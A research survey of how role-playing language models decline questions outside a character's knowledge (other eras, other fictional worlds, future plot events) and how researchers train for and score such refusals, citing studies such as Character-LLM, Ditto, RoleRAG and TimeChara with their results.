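# When role-playing language models should decline questions outside their character's knowledge, and how refusals are scored

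## What it means for a played character not to know something

A role-playing language model speaks as a particular person or fictional character, such as Julius Caesar, Hermione Granger or a shopkeeper in a video game. People use these models for companionship, games, interactive fiction and teaching, and for simulations in which many artificial characters live together. The model can usually answer far more questions than its character could. Caesar never heard of a smartphone, but the model that plays him can explain how one works. If a user asks Caesar about smartphones, the model can either explain them or stay faithful to the character and respond as someone who has never heard of them.

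A character's knowledge boundary separates what the character could know from what it could not. A question is out-of-scope if its answer, or its whole subject, lies beyond that boundary. Most researchers who have written about out-of-scope questions think the model should usually decline them, but they differ on what a good refusal contains and how to score one.

### How a model comes to play a character

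Role-playing usually begins with a prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical one. It tells the model to answer as the character would, in the character's tone and vocabulary, and never to reveal that it is an AI. Next comes a profile, which for Gandalf, the wizard of *The Lord of the Rings*, covers his powers, history, personality and the limits of his abilities and knowledge. Finally, the prompt tells the model to refuse any question that goes beyond the character's knowledge or contradicts the profile. Oddly, it also tells the model that it must know everything about the character, which would include facts about Gandalf that he doesn't know himself.

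In games, the prompt often holds more than a character's profile. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes how games and simulations keep a running record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. They pass this record to the model, which speaks as one character at a time.

The alternative is further training. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model use a character's Wikipedia page to list scenes that probably took place in the character's life, then write each scene as a script, including the character's private thoughts. They then trained a separate copy of a small model on each character's scripts. The nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, had 1,400 to 2,200 scenes each.

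Neither method removes what the model already learned. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a role, and what it learned stays in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This is its parametric knowledge. Its contextual knowledge is whatever the prompt supplies, such as a profile or a scene. (Here, a model "knows" a fact only in the sense that it can produce it when asked.) Either kind of knowledge can include things the character doesn't know. A model playing Caesar has the rules of the programming language Python in its weights, and a game character's prompt may include a conversation from the next room.

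Shao and colleagues called replies that express knowledge at odds with the character's identity or era "character hallucinations", and later researchers kept the term. It is a little misleading, because hallucination in a language model ordinarily means making things up, whereas a character hallucination can be true. To reduce these replies, Shao and colleagues added a few "protective" scenes to the training scripts, in which another speaker keeps pressing the character about things it could not know and the character responds with bewilderment.

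### Where a character's knowledge ends

The most obvious boundary is the character's era. Shao and colleagues give the example of an ancient Roman who is asked to write Python and should be baffled by the request. Another boundary is the character's fictional world, so Gandalf should not know about Harry Potter. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, a test with 40 characters from five cultural regions, extend this boundary to exclude any named person or thing outside the character's narrative or historical universe. Their rule therefore covers real historical figures as well as invented ones.

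When a question concerns something outside the character's story, the character lacks the entire subject. Within the story, the character knows the people and places and lacks only some fact about them, which makes the boundary much easier to miss. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fixes each character at a chosen moment of the plot. Harry Potter in his first year at school cannot say who his wife is, because he marries years later. *TimeChara* also includes questions about events that the character did not attend. Ron saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas but Hermione did not, so the right answer to a question about whether they saw it depends on which of them is answering.

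A character can know about an event without having been there. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists four ways a character in a novel can come to know a fact: taking part, looking on, belonging to an organisation where the fact is public, or sharing the common knowledge of the story's world. Its example of a failure is Inspector Lestrade confirming a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street. The deduction is correct, but Lestrade was not there to hear it.

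A character can also be present and still miss what happens. In Zhang's example, two mechanics discuss a mirror hidden in the warehouse. They are speaking Spanish, which a character standing nearby doesn't know, and a companion asks that character what the mechanics said. The model has the sentence in its prompt and can translate it, but the character heard only foreign speech. The same applies to speech out of earshot, actions out of sight and private messages between other people. In these cases, the fact the character doesn't know is part of the model's contextual knowledge, often beside a note that the character did not perceive it.

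A question about something the character knows can also have a false premise, meaning that it takes for granted something untrue about the character or its world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks Gandalf how he used invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders on the way to Weathertop. Gandalf would know that he used none, so he should correct the user rather than plead ignorance. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, separate mistakes that a character could correct from those beyond its understanding. For example, Isaac Newton should correct a user who names the wrong inventor of the microscope, but a mention of Marie Curie should only puzzle him.

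### Ignorance, safety and secrecy

Chatbots also refuse questions for other reasons, such as safety, sometimes in nearly the same words. OpenAI's description of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, connects refusals with the aim of avoiding "facilitating harm or abuse". A safety refusal depends on the harm an answer could cause, and it should hold whichever character the model is playing. A model playing Caesar declines to explain a smartphone only because Caesar wouldn't know what one is, and it would explain one as soon as the user ended the role-play.

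A model may also decline because it lacks the answer. Liu and colleagues review research on teaching models to admit this, some of which works by detecting when a model has low confidence in what it is about to say. Low confidence is a poor guide when a model plays Caesar, because the model can describe a smartphone with high confidence. The model may also lack information that the character has, such as the name of a minor character's own village in an obscure novel. A model also needs information to portray a character's ignorance well. It has no reason to make Hermione say she was elsewhere that Christmas unless it has that fact.

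Keeping a secret differs from not knowing, because the character has the fact and a motive to hide it. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play party games such as Chameleon and Spyfall, where most of the players share a secret word or location and try to keep it from an opponent. Half of the models gave their side's secret away. Changing the subject can be good play in such a game, but when a character simply does not know the answer, it leaves the question unaddressed.

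### One question, seven replies

Liu and colleagues suppose that a user asks Gandalf who murdered Harry Potter's parents. The wording in the right-hand column is illustrative.

| Kind of reply | What defines it | Gandalf might reply |
|---|---|---|
| In-character refusal with a reason | Makes clear, in the character's voice, that he does not know, and why | "Potter? I have walked these lands for many lives of men and met no family of that name." |
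| Flat refusal | Declines with no reason and no trace of the character | "I cannot answer that question." |
| Refusal out of character | Declines by dropping the role | "As an AI playing Gandalf, I should not know about Harry Potter." |
| Evasion | Neither answers nor admits ignorance | "Grief visits many houses. But what news from the Shire?" |
| Leak | Reveals true information the character could not have | "Lord Voldemort killed them." |
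| Fabrication | Invents an answer | "Orcs took them on the road to Bree." |
| Denial that leaks | Professes ignorance while showing knowledge | "I know nothing of Voldemort, nor of what he did to the Potters." |

Flat refusals are common in research partly because multiple-choice tests need a fixed option for declining. The one in the table is an answer option from Han and colleagues. It works for counting, but a user who saw it in conversation could not tell whether Gandalf does not know, will not say, or has run into a safety rule. For free conversation, Tang and colleagues instruct the model to say in character that it lacks the information. Stepping out of the role is clearer to the user but spoils the performance. Under the scoring instructions in *MOA* (2025), a paper on training role-playing models, a reply in which the character calls itself an "AI Model" counts as a complete disregard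 for the persona. Evasion is harder to identify from a single reply. Shao and colleagues used a chatbot as interviewer and had it ask follow-up questions whenever the character dodged.

A denial that reveals the knowledge being denied is the easiest of these to mistake for success. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play Newton, it denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time but showed in the same reply that it knew about her work in chemistry. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case from a game based on *Toy Story*, in which a model narrated for a player in the role of Woody. According to the game's record, no toy yet knew of Buzz Lightyear. The narrator wrote that there was no sign of Buzz Lightyear, which was accurate but revealed his name. Even the model answer that Liu and colleagues propose for Gandalf comes close to this,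 because he replies that the "story" of Harry Potter is no part of his world, though the user never mentioned that Harry Potter was a story.

The opposite error, over-refusal, is declining a question that the character could have answered. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Gandalf who, asked how he felt on first seeing Frodo, replies that he has no memory of meeting a Frodo. They therefore include accuracy in their definition of refusal ability. A model has to notice the conflict, refuse clearly with a suitable explanation, and refuse only where a conflict exists.

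### Reasons for declining

Ahn and colleagues argue that users enjoy role-play more when a character knows only what has happened up to its point in the story. A character who doesn't know its fate draws users in more than one who knows how the story ends. It also avoids spoiling the plot for users who are, for example, waiting for a television adaptation of books published long ago. Fans who write new stories together from a chosen point in the plot also need characters who don't know what happens after it.

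In games, a character's ignorance matters because some rules have no effect without it. If the character who speaks no Spanish can report what the mechanics said, the language barrier makes no difference. Zhang points out that deduction and stealth games depend on some characters not knowing what others know. Ignorance matters even more in simulations, because people may draw conclusions from them. A simulation of a rumour can't show how it spreads if the characters act on news that nobody has told them.

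Liu and colleagues add that a model which fails to refuse may spread inaccurate information. This argument is good against fabrication but weaker against leaks, since the leaked answer about Harry Potter's parents is correct. Zhang and colleagues worry that mistakes may spread through training data, since developers increasingly use language models to write the dialogues that train new role-playing models. If a model playing Newton is familiar with Marie Curie, the new models may learn the same mistake. But a refusal is a failure for a user who needed the answer or wanted the scene to keep moving.

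### How researchers score a reply

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but replies in free conversation have to be read and judged. Researchers mostly use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives the standard description of this method and notes that such judges have systematic biases. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that human raters are slow and expensive, and that comparison with a reference answer works badly when many different replies would be right. It also gives a reason for caution about judge models. When asked to pick from a short list which character had spoken a line, the best model was right 68.8% of the time and people 90.8%. The test included only items on which another strong model was unsure, so the gap applies to hard cases. In *Collaborative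 Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), the average score of three judge models tracked human ratings closely.

A judge can score replies on a binary or graded scale. Ahn and colleagues give their judge a written note of what the character knows at that point in the story, and the judge gives 1 to a reply that fits the note and 0 to one that contradicts it. On one of the graded scales that Liu and colleagues use, a reply scores 0 if it shows no sign that a refusal was called for, 1 if it recognises the need to refuse but does not refuse, and 2 if it also clearly refuses. A Gandalf who says he doesn't know the Potters but then names their killer would score 0 on the binary scale, the same as one who names the killer outright, but 1 on the graded scale.

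## Questions from another era or another fictional world

Researchers started with questions that the character obviously could not answer, even to someone who doesn't know the plot, such as asking Beethoven to write a computer program or asking Alice in Wonderland about a television cartoon. Many of the early methods for teaching a model to decline, and for scoring its refusals, come from work on these questions.

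### Protective scenes

Shao and colleagues, who named character hallucination in 2023, doubted that a prompt could fully solve it, so they trained their models to act ignorant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the protective scenes for this training, as well as the ordinary ones. The instructions for the protective scenes asked for a script of at least 1,200 words between a performer acting as the character and a stranger with an invented name such as Lily or Miles. The stranger subtly tries to provoke the performer into saying things the real person never would, for example by asking about relationships that never existed or objects unknown in that person's era. If the real person would have lost their temper, the performer must too.

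Each character had fewer than 100 of these scenes, a small share of its training scripts. Shao and colleagues illustrate their effect by asking models playing Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a standard way to sort a list, in Python. The model trained with protective scenes replied that it did not understand the question and asked for an explanation, while the model trained without them answered it. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a prompt alone, said it was "not familiar with this 'Python'" but went on to compare arranging notes in a piece of music with arranging elements in a sorting algorithm.

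Shao and colleagues offer only this one example as evidence for the protective scenes specifically, and their trained models still made mistakes. When asked about the car he drove yesterday, the trained Spartacus said it was a chariot pulled by two horses. He avoided mentioning modern machinery but treated "car" as a word he knew. ChatGPT's Spartacus did better by asking what a car was. The trained Voldemort named *The Wizard of Oz* as his favourite film and said it reminded him of his own journey to find his true home.

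Shao and colleagues tested the models with 857 stand-alone questions and 450 more for longer interviews. GPT-3.5 rated five qualities one at a time, including "Avoiding Hallucination", on a scale from 1 to 7. It received the character's profile and fixed instructions to work out what the character would know, find the knowledge that the replies drew on, compare the two, and give a lower score if they conflicted. It had to write out its reasoning before giving a number.

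The instructions did not define the points on the scale, so the judge had no guidance on how a 3 differs from a 5, or how to score a Beethoven who denies knowing Python and then discusses sorting algorithms. The judge also had to decide which knowledge was out of bounds, and Ahn and colleagues later called the method inaccurate for this reason. On these ratings, the trained models made fewer such errors than Alpaca and Vicuna, general-purpose models of the same size. Across all five qualities, they were comparable to ChatGPT, a stronger model.

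### Questions that one character can answer and another cannot

In *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to play thousands of characters, whereas Shao and colleagues needed a separate model for each. Lu and Yu's method, Ditto, assumes that the text a language model was trained on already covers many characters, so the model can produce its own training material without imitating a stronger model.

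They collected profiles of 3,902 real and fictional characters from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They then paired characters at random, showed the model both profiles, and asked it for three questions that the first character could answer and the second could not. Each question had to fit the first character's era and setting but go beyond the second's era, genre, occupation, age or knowledge. The model also had to explain why one character could answer and the other couldn't.

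Lu and colleagues use Peter Griffin, from the cartoon *Family Guy*, and Alice as their example pair. A question about Peter's fights with Ernie the Giant Chicken is ordinary for Peter, but they call it a contrastive question when it is put to Alice. A list of characters can therefore supply almost any number of out-of-scope questions, each with a reason why it is out of scope.

Next, the model answered the questions in character with the full profile in its prompt. The instructions told it to refuse any question that did not match its identity, explain the refusal step by step based on that identity, and stay in the role. Finally, Lu and colleagues trained the model on these conversations with the profile replaced by a very brief introduction of the character. The model therefore had to learn to use its parametric knowledge to produce the kind of reply it had earlier based on the profile.

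Annotators checked 400 of the questions and found that larger models wrote far more accurate ones, but even the largest made noticeable errors. The refusals could also be flawed. In the illustration, Alice tells the user, "you may be blending different characters from separate works of fiction". This reply is clear and gives a reason, but Alice should not know that she is in a work of fiction. A model trained on replies like this may learn to break character when it refuses.

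### Scoring a refusal as yes or no

Lu and colleagues also replaced the 1-to-7 rating with a simpler measure called "unknown question rejection". They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a test set of 100 characters who did not appear in the training data, with 498 turns of conversation in total. People then labelled each question according to whether it lay beyond the character's knowledge. During the test, the role-playing model received only a line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England." A judge model, also GPT-4 Turbo, classified each reply three times as refusing the question or not, and the majority result was used.

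The score is the accuracy of these refusals. Lu and colleagues label out-of-scope questions 1 in their released test data, which suggests that refusing an answerable question counts as an error. If so, a model could not get full marks by refusing everything. But accuracy alone does not show whether a model's errors are leaks, fabrications or over-refusals.

The table gives this score for some of the models tested, and a separate score for how accurately they conveyed what the character does know. Lu and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of models.

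| Model | Rejection accuracy (0–1) | Knowledge of the character (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.91 | 8.33 |
| Xingchen, built for role-play | 0.87 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 7.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.82 | 7.33 |
| Qwen 72B after Ditto | 0.82 | 6.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 6.33 |
| CharacterGLM, built for role-play | 0.80 | 4.73 |
| Qwen 72B before Ditto | 0.67 | 4.92 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.66 | 5.02 |

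Ditto raised rejection scores at all four model sizes that Lu and colleagues tested, from 0.65 to 0.73 for the smallest and from 0.67 to 0.82 for the largest. They had deliberately stripped the starting models of role-play training, so the gains are measured from a low base. A good rejection score also doesn't guarantee a good portrayal. Xingchen declined more accurately than GPT-4 but conveyed much less about its characters.

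Still, information about the character helps a model decline. The smallest Qwen model's rejection accuracy was 0.79 with the full profile in its prompt and 0.73 without it. The profile brought this very small model close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had only the one-line introduction. Lu and colleagues also trained each of the four Qwen models on conversations written by each of the others. The models easily learned to keep a consistent identity, even from a weaker teacher. They learned rejection less easily, and small models gained little from a much stronger teacher, apparently because declining depends on knowing who the character is, and training on another model's refusals does not supply that knowledge.

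The yes-or-no verdict can miss knowledge that a character reveals while refusing a question, as one of Lu and colleagues' examples shows. A user asks Edward III, who reigned in the fourteenth century, about Australia's part in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He replies that his campaigns were closer to home, unlike "conflicts that would occur centuries later". The judge correctly decides that he rejects the question, but his reply also shows that he knows roughly when the Iraq War took place. The judge is instructed to check only whether the reply refuses "due to limited knowledge or other reasons", so a refusal can pass even if it reveals knowledge the character shouldn't have, and so can a flat refusal.

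### Checking the question before answering

Ditto changes the model's weights, whereas *RoleRAG* (Wang, Leung and Shen, 2025) leaves them unchanged and adds relevant text to the prompt. The system retrieves this text using a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things linked by their relationships, which a language model builds from encyclopedia articles and novels. Because one character may have several names (Anakin Skywalker is also Darth Vader), the system first merges the names that refer to the same person.

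When a user asks a question, a language model generates context that an answer might involve. It then lists the entities (people, things and topics) in both the question and that context, and labels each as familiar or unfamiliar to the character, with a reason. If a user asks Beethoven about Haydn and Mozart, the system marks both as familiar and retrieves information about them and their ties to Beethoven from the graph. If a user asks an ancient figure about the Apollo 11 moon landing, the system marks the subject as outside the character's knowledge and passes that label and the reason to the role-playing model. The role-playing model then writes the reply.

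Wang and colleagues kept the name "unknown question rejection" but set stricter criteria. GPT-4o scores each reply 1 or 0. A reply about something the character knows must agree with the character's established story. If the subject belongs to another period or universe, the reply should "logically and explicitly reject the question" instead of giving a detailed or invented answer. Evasion should therefore fail because it is not explicit, and so should a refusal that makes no sense for the character. A separate prompt for scoring hallucinations lets a character mention a foreign topic if the user raised it, so Beethoven can repeat the word "Python", but answering in great detail counts as a hallucination.

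Wang and colleagues tested the system on a Chinese question set with five historical and fictional figures, and on the questions from Shao and colleagues. Both sets include out-of-scope questions. People checked and corrected the judge's scores on the Chinese set. Checking the other set by hand would have taken much longer, so Wang and colleagues averaged two runs of the judge.

| Model | Chinese set, plain prompt | Chinese set, RoleRAG | Shao and colleagues' questions, plain prompt | Shao and colleagues' questions, RoleRAG |
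|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Pro, built for role-play | 0.860 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.925 | 0.978 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.689 | 0.837 | 0.929 | 0.974 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.734 | 0.832 | 0.907 | 0.974 |
| Mistral-Small 22B | 0.510 | 0.678 | 0.894 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.462 | 0.661 | 0.819 | 0.908 |

RoleRAG beat the plain prompt every time, but it did not always beat the alternatives. On the Chinese set, Mistral-Small did better with a short character profile (0.711) than with RoleRAG, and Llama 3.1 did better with an ordinary knowledge graph (0.678).

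Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On the Chinese set, the score was 0.745 with neither name merging nor their retrieval method, 0.770 with merging alone, 0.762 with their retrieval alone, and 0.857 with both. Each part adds little without the other, probably because the familiarity check relies on a summary of the character drawn from the graph, and the summary is poor if half the facts about Anakin are stored under Vader. The experiment did not test the out-of-scope warning separately from the rest of the retrieval method, so the warning's own contribution is unknown.

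These scores are hard to interpret because most of the questions were in scope. By Wang and colleagues' count, 117 of the 357 questions in the Chinese set were out of scope, as were 45 of the 859 in the set from Shao and colleagues. A reply to an in-scope question earns a 1 if it fits the character's story, so a model that never refused anything could score up to 0.67 on the Chinese set and 0.95 on the other. That 0.95 is higher than every plain-prompt score in the table for Shao and colleagues' questions. The two lowest plain-prompt scores on the Chinese set are below 0.67, so those models must have failed on many questions that the character could have answered.

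Some of the improvement must still come from refusals. Even if GPT-4o mini with RoleRAG answered every ordinary question on the Chinese set correctly, its score of 0.857 means that it handled at least 66 of the 117 out-of-scope questions properly. The same calculation for a plain prompt gives a minimum of only 15. The count of 45 also weakens the evidence from 2023, because if about one stand-alone question in twenty was out of scope, the ratings for "Avoiding Hallucination" mostly reflected how the models answered ordinary questions about a character's life.

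### What the distance makes easy

Distant questions are popular partly because people can label them quickly and mostly agree, though some cases are awkward. Giving Voldemort a taste in films is poor characterisation and looks like an obvious error, but he could have known about films, since in the novels he grows up in a London orphanage in the 1930s, and *The Wizard of Oz* came out in 1939.

A larger problem is that a model can pass without keeping track of what the character knows. A model playing Alice can notice that Ernie the Giant Chicken does not belong in Wonderland without knowing what she has seen or heard there. RoleRAG looks for the same kind of mismatch by checking entities one at a time. This works when a question contains an unfamiliar name, but not when it comes from the character's own story, where every name is familiar. For this reason, Ahn and colleagues dismiss questions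 from a distant era or story as easy.

A failure on a distant question is therefore more informative than a success, because a model that writes Python while playing Beethoven has missed even the most obvious limit on the character's knowledge. Some distant questions are hard for recent models. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 denied knowing a subject and then answered a question about it in 4.5% of cases involving modern concepts, but in 87.8% of cases involving people from outside the character's world.

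A test with only out-of-scope questions has a further flaw, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) guarded against this by pairing 18,000 questions designed to provoke what they call cross-universe hallucination with 18,000 open-ended questions that the character should be able to answer. They also rejected overall ratings like those of Shao and colleagues as "highly subjective", and instead split each reply into single facts and measured both the number and the share that were correct.

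Counting the correct facts in each reply helps show whether a method is too cautious. Sadeq and colleagues' own method, RoleFact, drafts a reply and checks each fact in it against retrieved parts of the script. If a fact is missing from those parts, RoleFact keeps it only if the model, when asked several times, confirms often enough that it belongs to the story. With GPT-3.5 on the cross-universe questions, this raised the share of correct facts from 0.61 to 0.72, while the number of correct facts per reply barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.7. A stricter version that kept only facts supported by the retrieved text raised the share only to 0.65 and cut the number to 2.8.

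A character can decline a question and still be worth talking to. In one RoleFact example, a user asks Anakin Skywalker how his friendship with Spock, from *Star Trek*, influenced his decisions in the Clone Wars. The unaided model accepts the friendship as real. With RoleFact, Anakin denies it but says that his mentor Obi-Wan and other Jedi influenced him, so he still answers part of the question.

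Tang and colleagues' 2026 test measures answering and declining on separate sets of multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of the questions, and the correct choice for the other 1,944 is to decline. A model that always declined would get only those 1,944 right.

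## Questions about events later in the character's own story

Ahn and colleagues found that a model can get just the timing wrong when a user asks a character about its own future. In their example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, whom he already knows. To avoid the mistake, the model has to work out when the marriage happens and compare that with Harry's current point in the story.

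### One event, five kinds of question

In 2024, Ahn and colleagues built *TimeChara* to test whether models can do this. It has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels: *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. They chose these series partly because language models remember them well, which gives a model plenty to leak. Each character speaks from a fixed moment, such as Halloween in Hermione's second year. (Liu and colleagues later extended this data for RoleRef, their own test of refusals.)

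GPT-4 Turbo summarised scenes from the books in one sentence each and listed who was present. Ahn and colleagues checked its work by hand and kept 1,643 of the summaries. Whether a question concerns the future depends on which character is asked and at what point in the story, so one event can be used to write every type of question. In the second Harry Potter book, for example, Harry and Ron cannot get through the barrier to their train platform, so they fly to school in an enchanted car.

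| Type of question | Who answers | Question | What a correct reply does | Number in *TimeChara* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Harry, end of first year | How did you feel when you and Ron took the car? | Shows no awareness of the flight | 2,923 |
| Absent from a past event | Hermione, second year | How did you feel when Harry and Ron took the car? | May discuss the flight but does not claim to have been there | 1,886 |
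| Present at a past event | Ron, second year | How did you feel when you and Harry took the car? | Remembers it correctly and does not deny being there | 3,459 |
| General past knowledge | Harry, end of second year | Why did you and Ron use the car? | Explains about the barrier | 1,379 |
| False premise | Harry, end of second year | Why did you and Ron consider swimming to school? | Corrects the user, because they flew | 1,248 |

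Ahn and colleagues also ask first-year Harry questions with false premises, such as how he joined Slytherin, when he is in Gryffindor. They wrote none about future events, because a character cannot correct a mistake about something that has not happened yet.

Characters should say they don't know only when the question is about their future. Hermione missed the flight in the car, but by Halloween she has heard all about it, and in the reference answer she explains that she was already on the train. Her reply would be wrong only if she claimed to have been in the car or misdescribed what happened.

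About half of the future questions follow fixed templates that describe the event in full, like the one in the table. In that question, the user tells first-year Harry about the car, and the model fails if Harry treats the flight as a memory. The sample answer begins, "Oh, I don't really know what you're talking about." The other half are freely worded questions about who, why or how, where the model can reveal a fact the user hasn't stated. If a user asks first-year Harry why he and Ron took the car, a model can reveal the answer by mentioning the barrier.

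### Giving the judge a label

Every question comes with a written label describing what the character may know. Under first-year Harry's label, he should be unaware of the flight and nothing in his reply should reveal it. For Hermione and Ron a year later, the label contains the text of the scene, a warning not to misremember it, and a note of whether the character was there. Freely worded questions about the past also come with the right answer. The labels average 543 words because many include a whole scene.

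The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scores a reply 0 if anything in it conflicts with the label and 1 otherwise. The character does not have to admit ignorance, so a first-year Harry who changed the subject without revealing anything about the car could score 1.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the labels help by marking 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies by hand as consistent or inconsistent with what the character knew. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then judged the same replies with and without the labels, and both were much more accurate with them. Without a label, the judge has to remember when the event took place and who was there, just as the role-playing model did. The label supplies that information, so the judge only has to compare two pieces of text.

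In a separate check, paid raters scored replies to 50 questions, and their totals were close to the judge's. The raters passed an average of 31.5 of the 50 replies that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from a plain prompt, and the judge passed 33. People also find this kind of scoring difficult. While recruiting raters to check the quality of the questions, Ahn and colleagues dropped nine of the raters after finding that some still struggled with the idea of what a character knows at a given moment.

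### How the models of 2024 did

Running the judge on the full set would have cost too much, so Ahn and colleagues sampled 600 questions. Of these, 200 were about the future, 100 about events the character had missed, 100 about events it had attended, and 200 about general past knowledge, half of them with false premises. In the prompt, they specified the character's point in the story and instructed the model not to mention anything later. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 1.

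| Model, plain prompt | Future | Absent | Present | General past knowledge and false premises | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |

The three OpenAI models could answer questions about the stories, as their high scores on events the character attended show, but they failed more than half of the questions about the future. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best of all when the character had been present at an event and worst when the character had been absent, apparently because it tended to say the character was there either way. Questions with false premises were also hard. GPT-4 Turbo scored 74% on accurate questions about general past knowledge and 44% on those containing a mistake.

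Distance in time matters as much within a story as it does between eras, and questions are harder when the character is closer to the event. Ahn and colleagues put 15 questions about the last part of the final Harry Potter book to Harry or Hermione at the start of each of the seven school years. GPT-4 Turbo got all 15 right when the character was four or more years away from the events, 14 when the gap was one to three years, and only seven in the final year, when the events were a few months away.

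The usual ways of improving a model's answers helped little. On future questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.5% when it reasoned step by step, 47.0% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 48.0% when it revised its own replies. Adding relevant passages from the novels lowered the score to 33.5%, since many of the passages came from later in the story. Removing those later passages raised the score to 50.0%, barely better than the plain prompt. The later chapters were still encoded in the model's weights, so it could draw on them even when they were not in the prompt.

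### Working out the timeline first

Narrative-Experts, the remedy that Ahn and colleagues propose, settles when the event happened and who was there before the model writes a reply. The same language model does each step under a different prompt:

1. A "temporal expert" identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question. The system compares that chapter with the character's current one. If the event comes later, it adds a hint to the role-playing prompt that the question concerns the character's future and that the character should not answer it.
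2. If the event is in the past, a "spatial expert" lists everyone who was at the scene. If the character is not on the list, the hint is to avoid implying that the character was there.
3. The role-playing model writes its reply with any hint in its prompt.

For first-year Harry and the flying car, the temporal expert should place the flight in the second book, and the second step is unnecessary.

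This roughly doubled the strongest models' scores on questions about future events. GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 94.5% and GPT-4 Turbo from 46.5% to 92.5%. Their overall scores rose to 82.2% and 83.3%. Adding passages from before the character's point in the story raised GPT-4o's overall score to 87.5%, the best result in the study. The models had the information to place the events in the story but did not use it reliably while speaking as the character.

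Weaker models gained less, for different reasons. Mistral's temporal expert recognised only 30.5% of future events, so the model usually received no hint. GPT-3.5 Turbo often received the right hint but didn't follow it. When passages from the novels were supplied, its temporal expert recognised 89.5% of future events, but only 46.0% of the model's replies to those questions were correct.

A wrong hint can also make a character deny its own past, which is a form of over-refusal. GPT-4o's score on events that the character had attended fell from 90.0% to 83.0%, and Ahn and colleagues attribute such losses largely to experts that put a past event in the future or left the character off the list. The loss is small compared with the gain on future questions, at least in a test where half of the questions about events concern the future. In ordinary conversation, users might ask about the past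 far more often, which would make the trade-off less favourable.

GPT-4o's replies also showed slightly less personality, falling from 6.26 to 6.02 on a separate 1-to-7 scale for how well a reply reflects the character. Ahn and colleagues explain that a character who says it doesn't know something has less chance to show its personality, and that the judge seemed to prefer characters who talked freely about things they should not know. A developer who used only the personality score would therefore reward replies that reveal such knowledge.

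### Keeping later events out of the character's memory

Later systems build the time limit into the character's memory. In *Living the Novel*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) let the user choose a character and a moment in the plot with a slider. The system stores the novel's people, events and relationships with the time each appears, and shows the model only what appears up to the chosen moment. They also trained the model on pairs of replies to questions about the future. The preferred reply was an in-character refusal, such as "I do not know of what you speak", and the rejected one was a correct answer that spoiled the plot.

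The system answered 100 questions about later events in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. A reply scored 1 if the character expressed ignorance and 0 if it revealed knowledge of those events. The full system averaged 90.8%, and with the time-limited memory but not the special training, it averaged 87.2%. Systems without that memory, including GPT-4o, averaged between 26.8% and 42.2%, so most of the improvement came from the memory.

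This seems to contradict the 2024 result, in which hiding later passages hardly helped. The likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which has probably memorized Jules Verne's plot less well than GPT-4 Turbo has memorized Harry Potter. Hiding later passages stops leaks that come from retrieved text, but a model that has memorized the book needs some other guidance on what to leave out. The test also could not detect over-refusal, because all 100 questions were about the future.

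*DREAM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using a time-stamped network of events that the model can search only up to the current moment in the story. GPT-4o compared pairs of conversations and picked the one that better avoided future knowledge. DREAM won 85% to 94% of the comparisons when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the characters, depending on the rival method, and 62% to 81% with Llama 3.1 8B. These win rates show which of two methods did better, but they don't measure how often either one used future knowledge.

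In longer stories, a character may reveal later events without being asked. Ma and colleagues report a game based on the film *Halloween* in which Laurie was not supposed to learn of the killer, Michael, until he had escaped from an institution. The model had her call out "Michael... Is that you?" before he escaped. An interview test like *TimeChara*, with one question and one reply, does not cover such cases.

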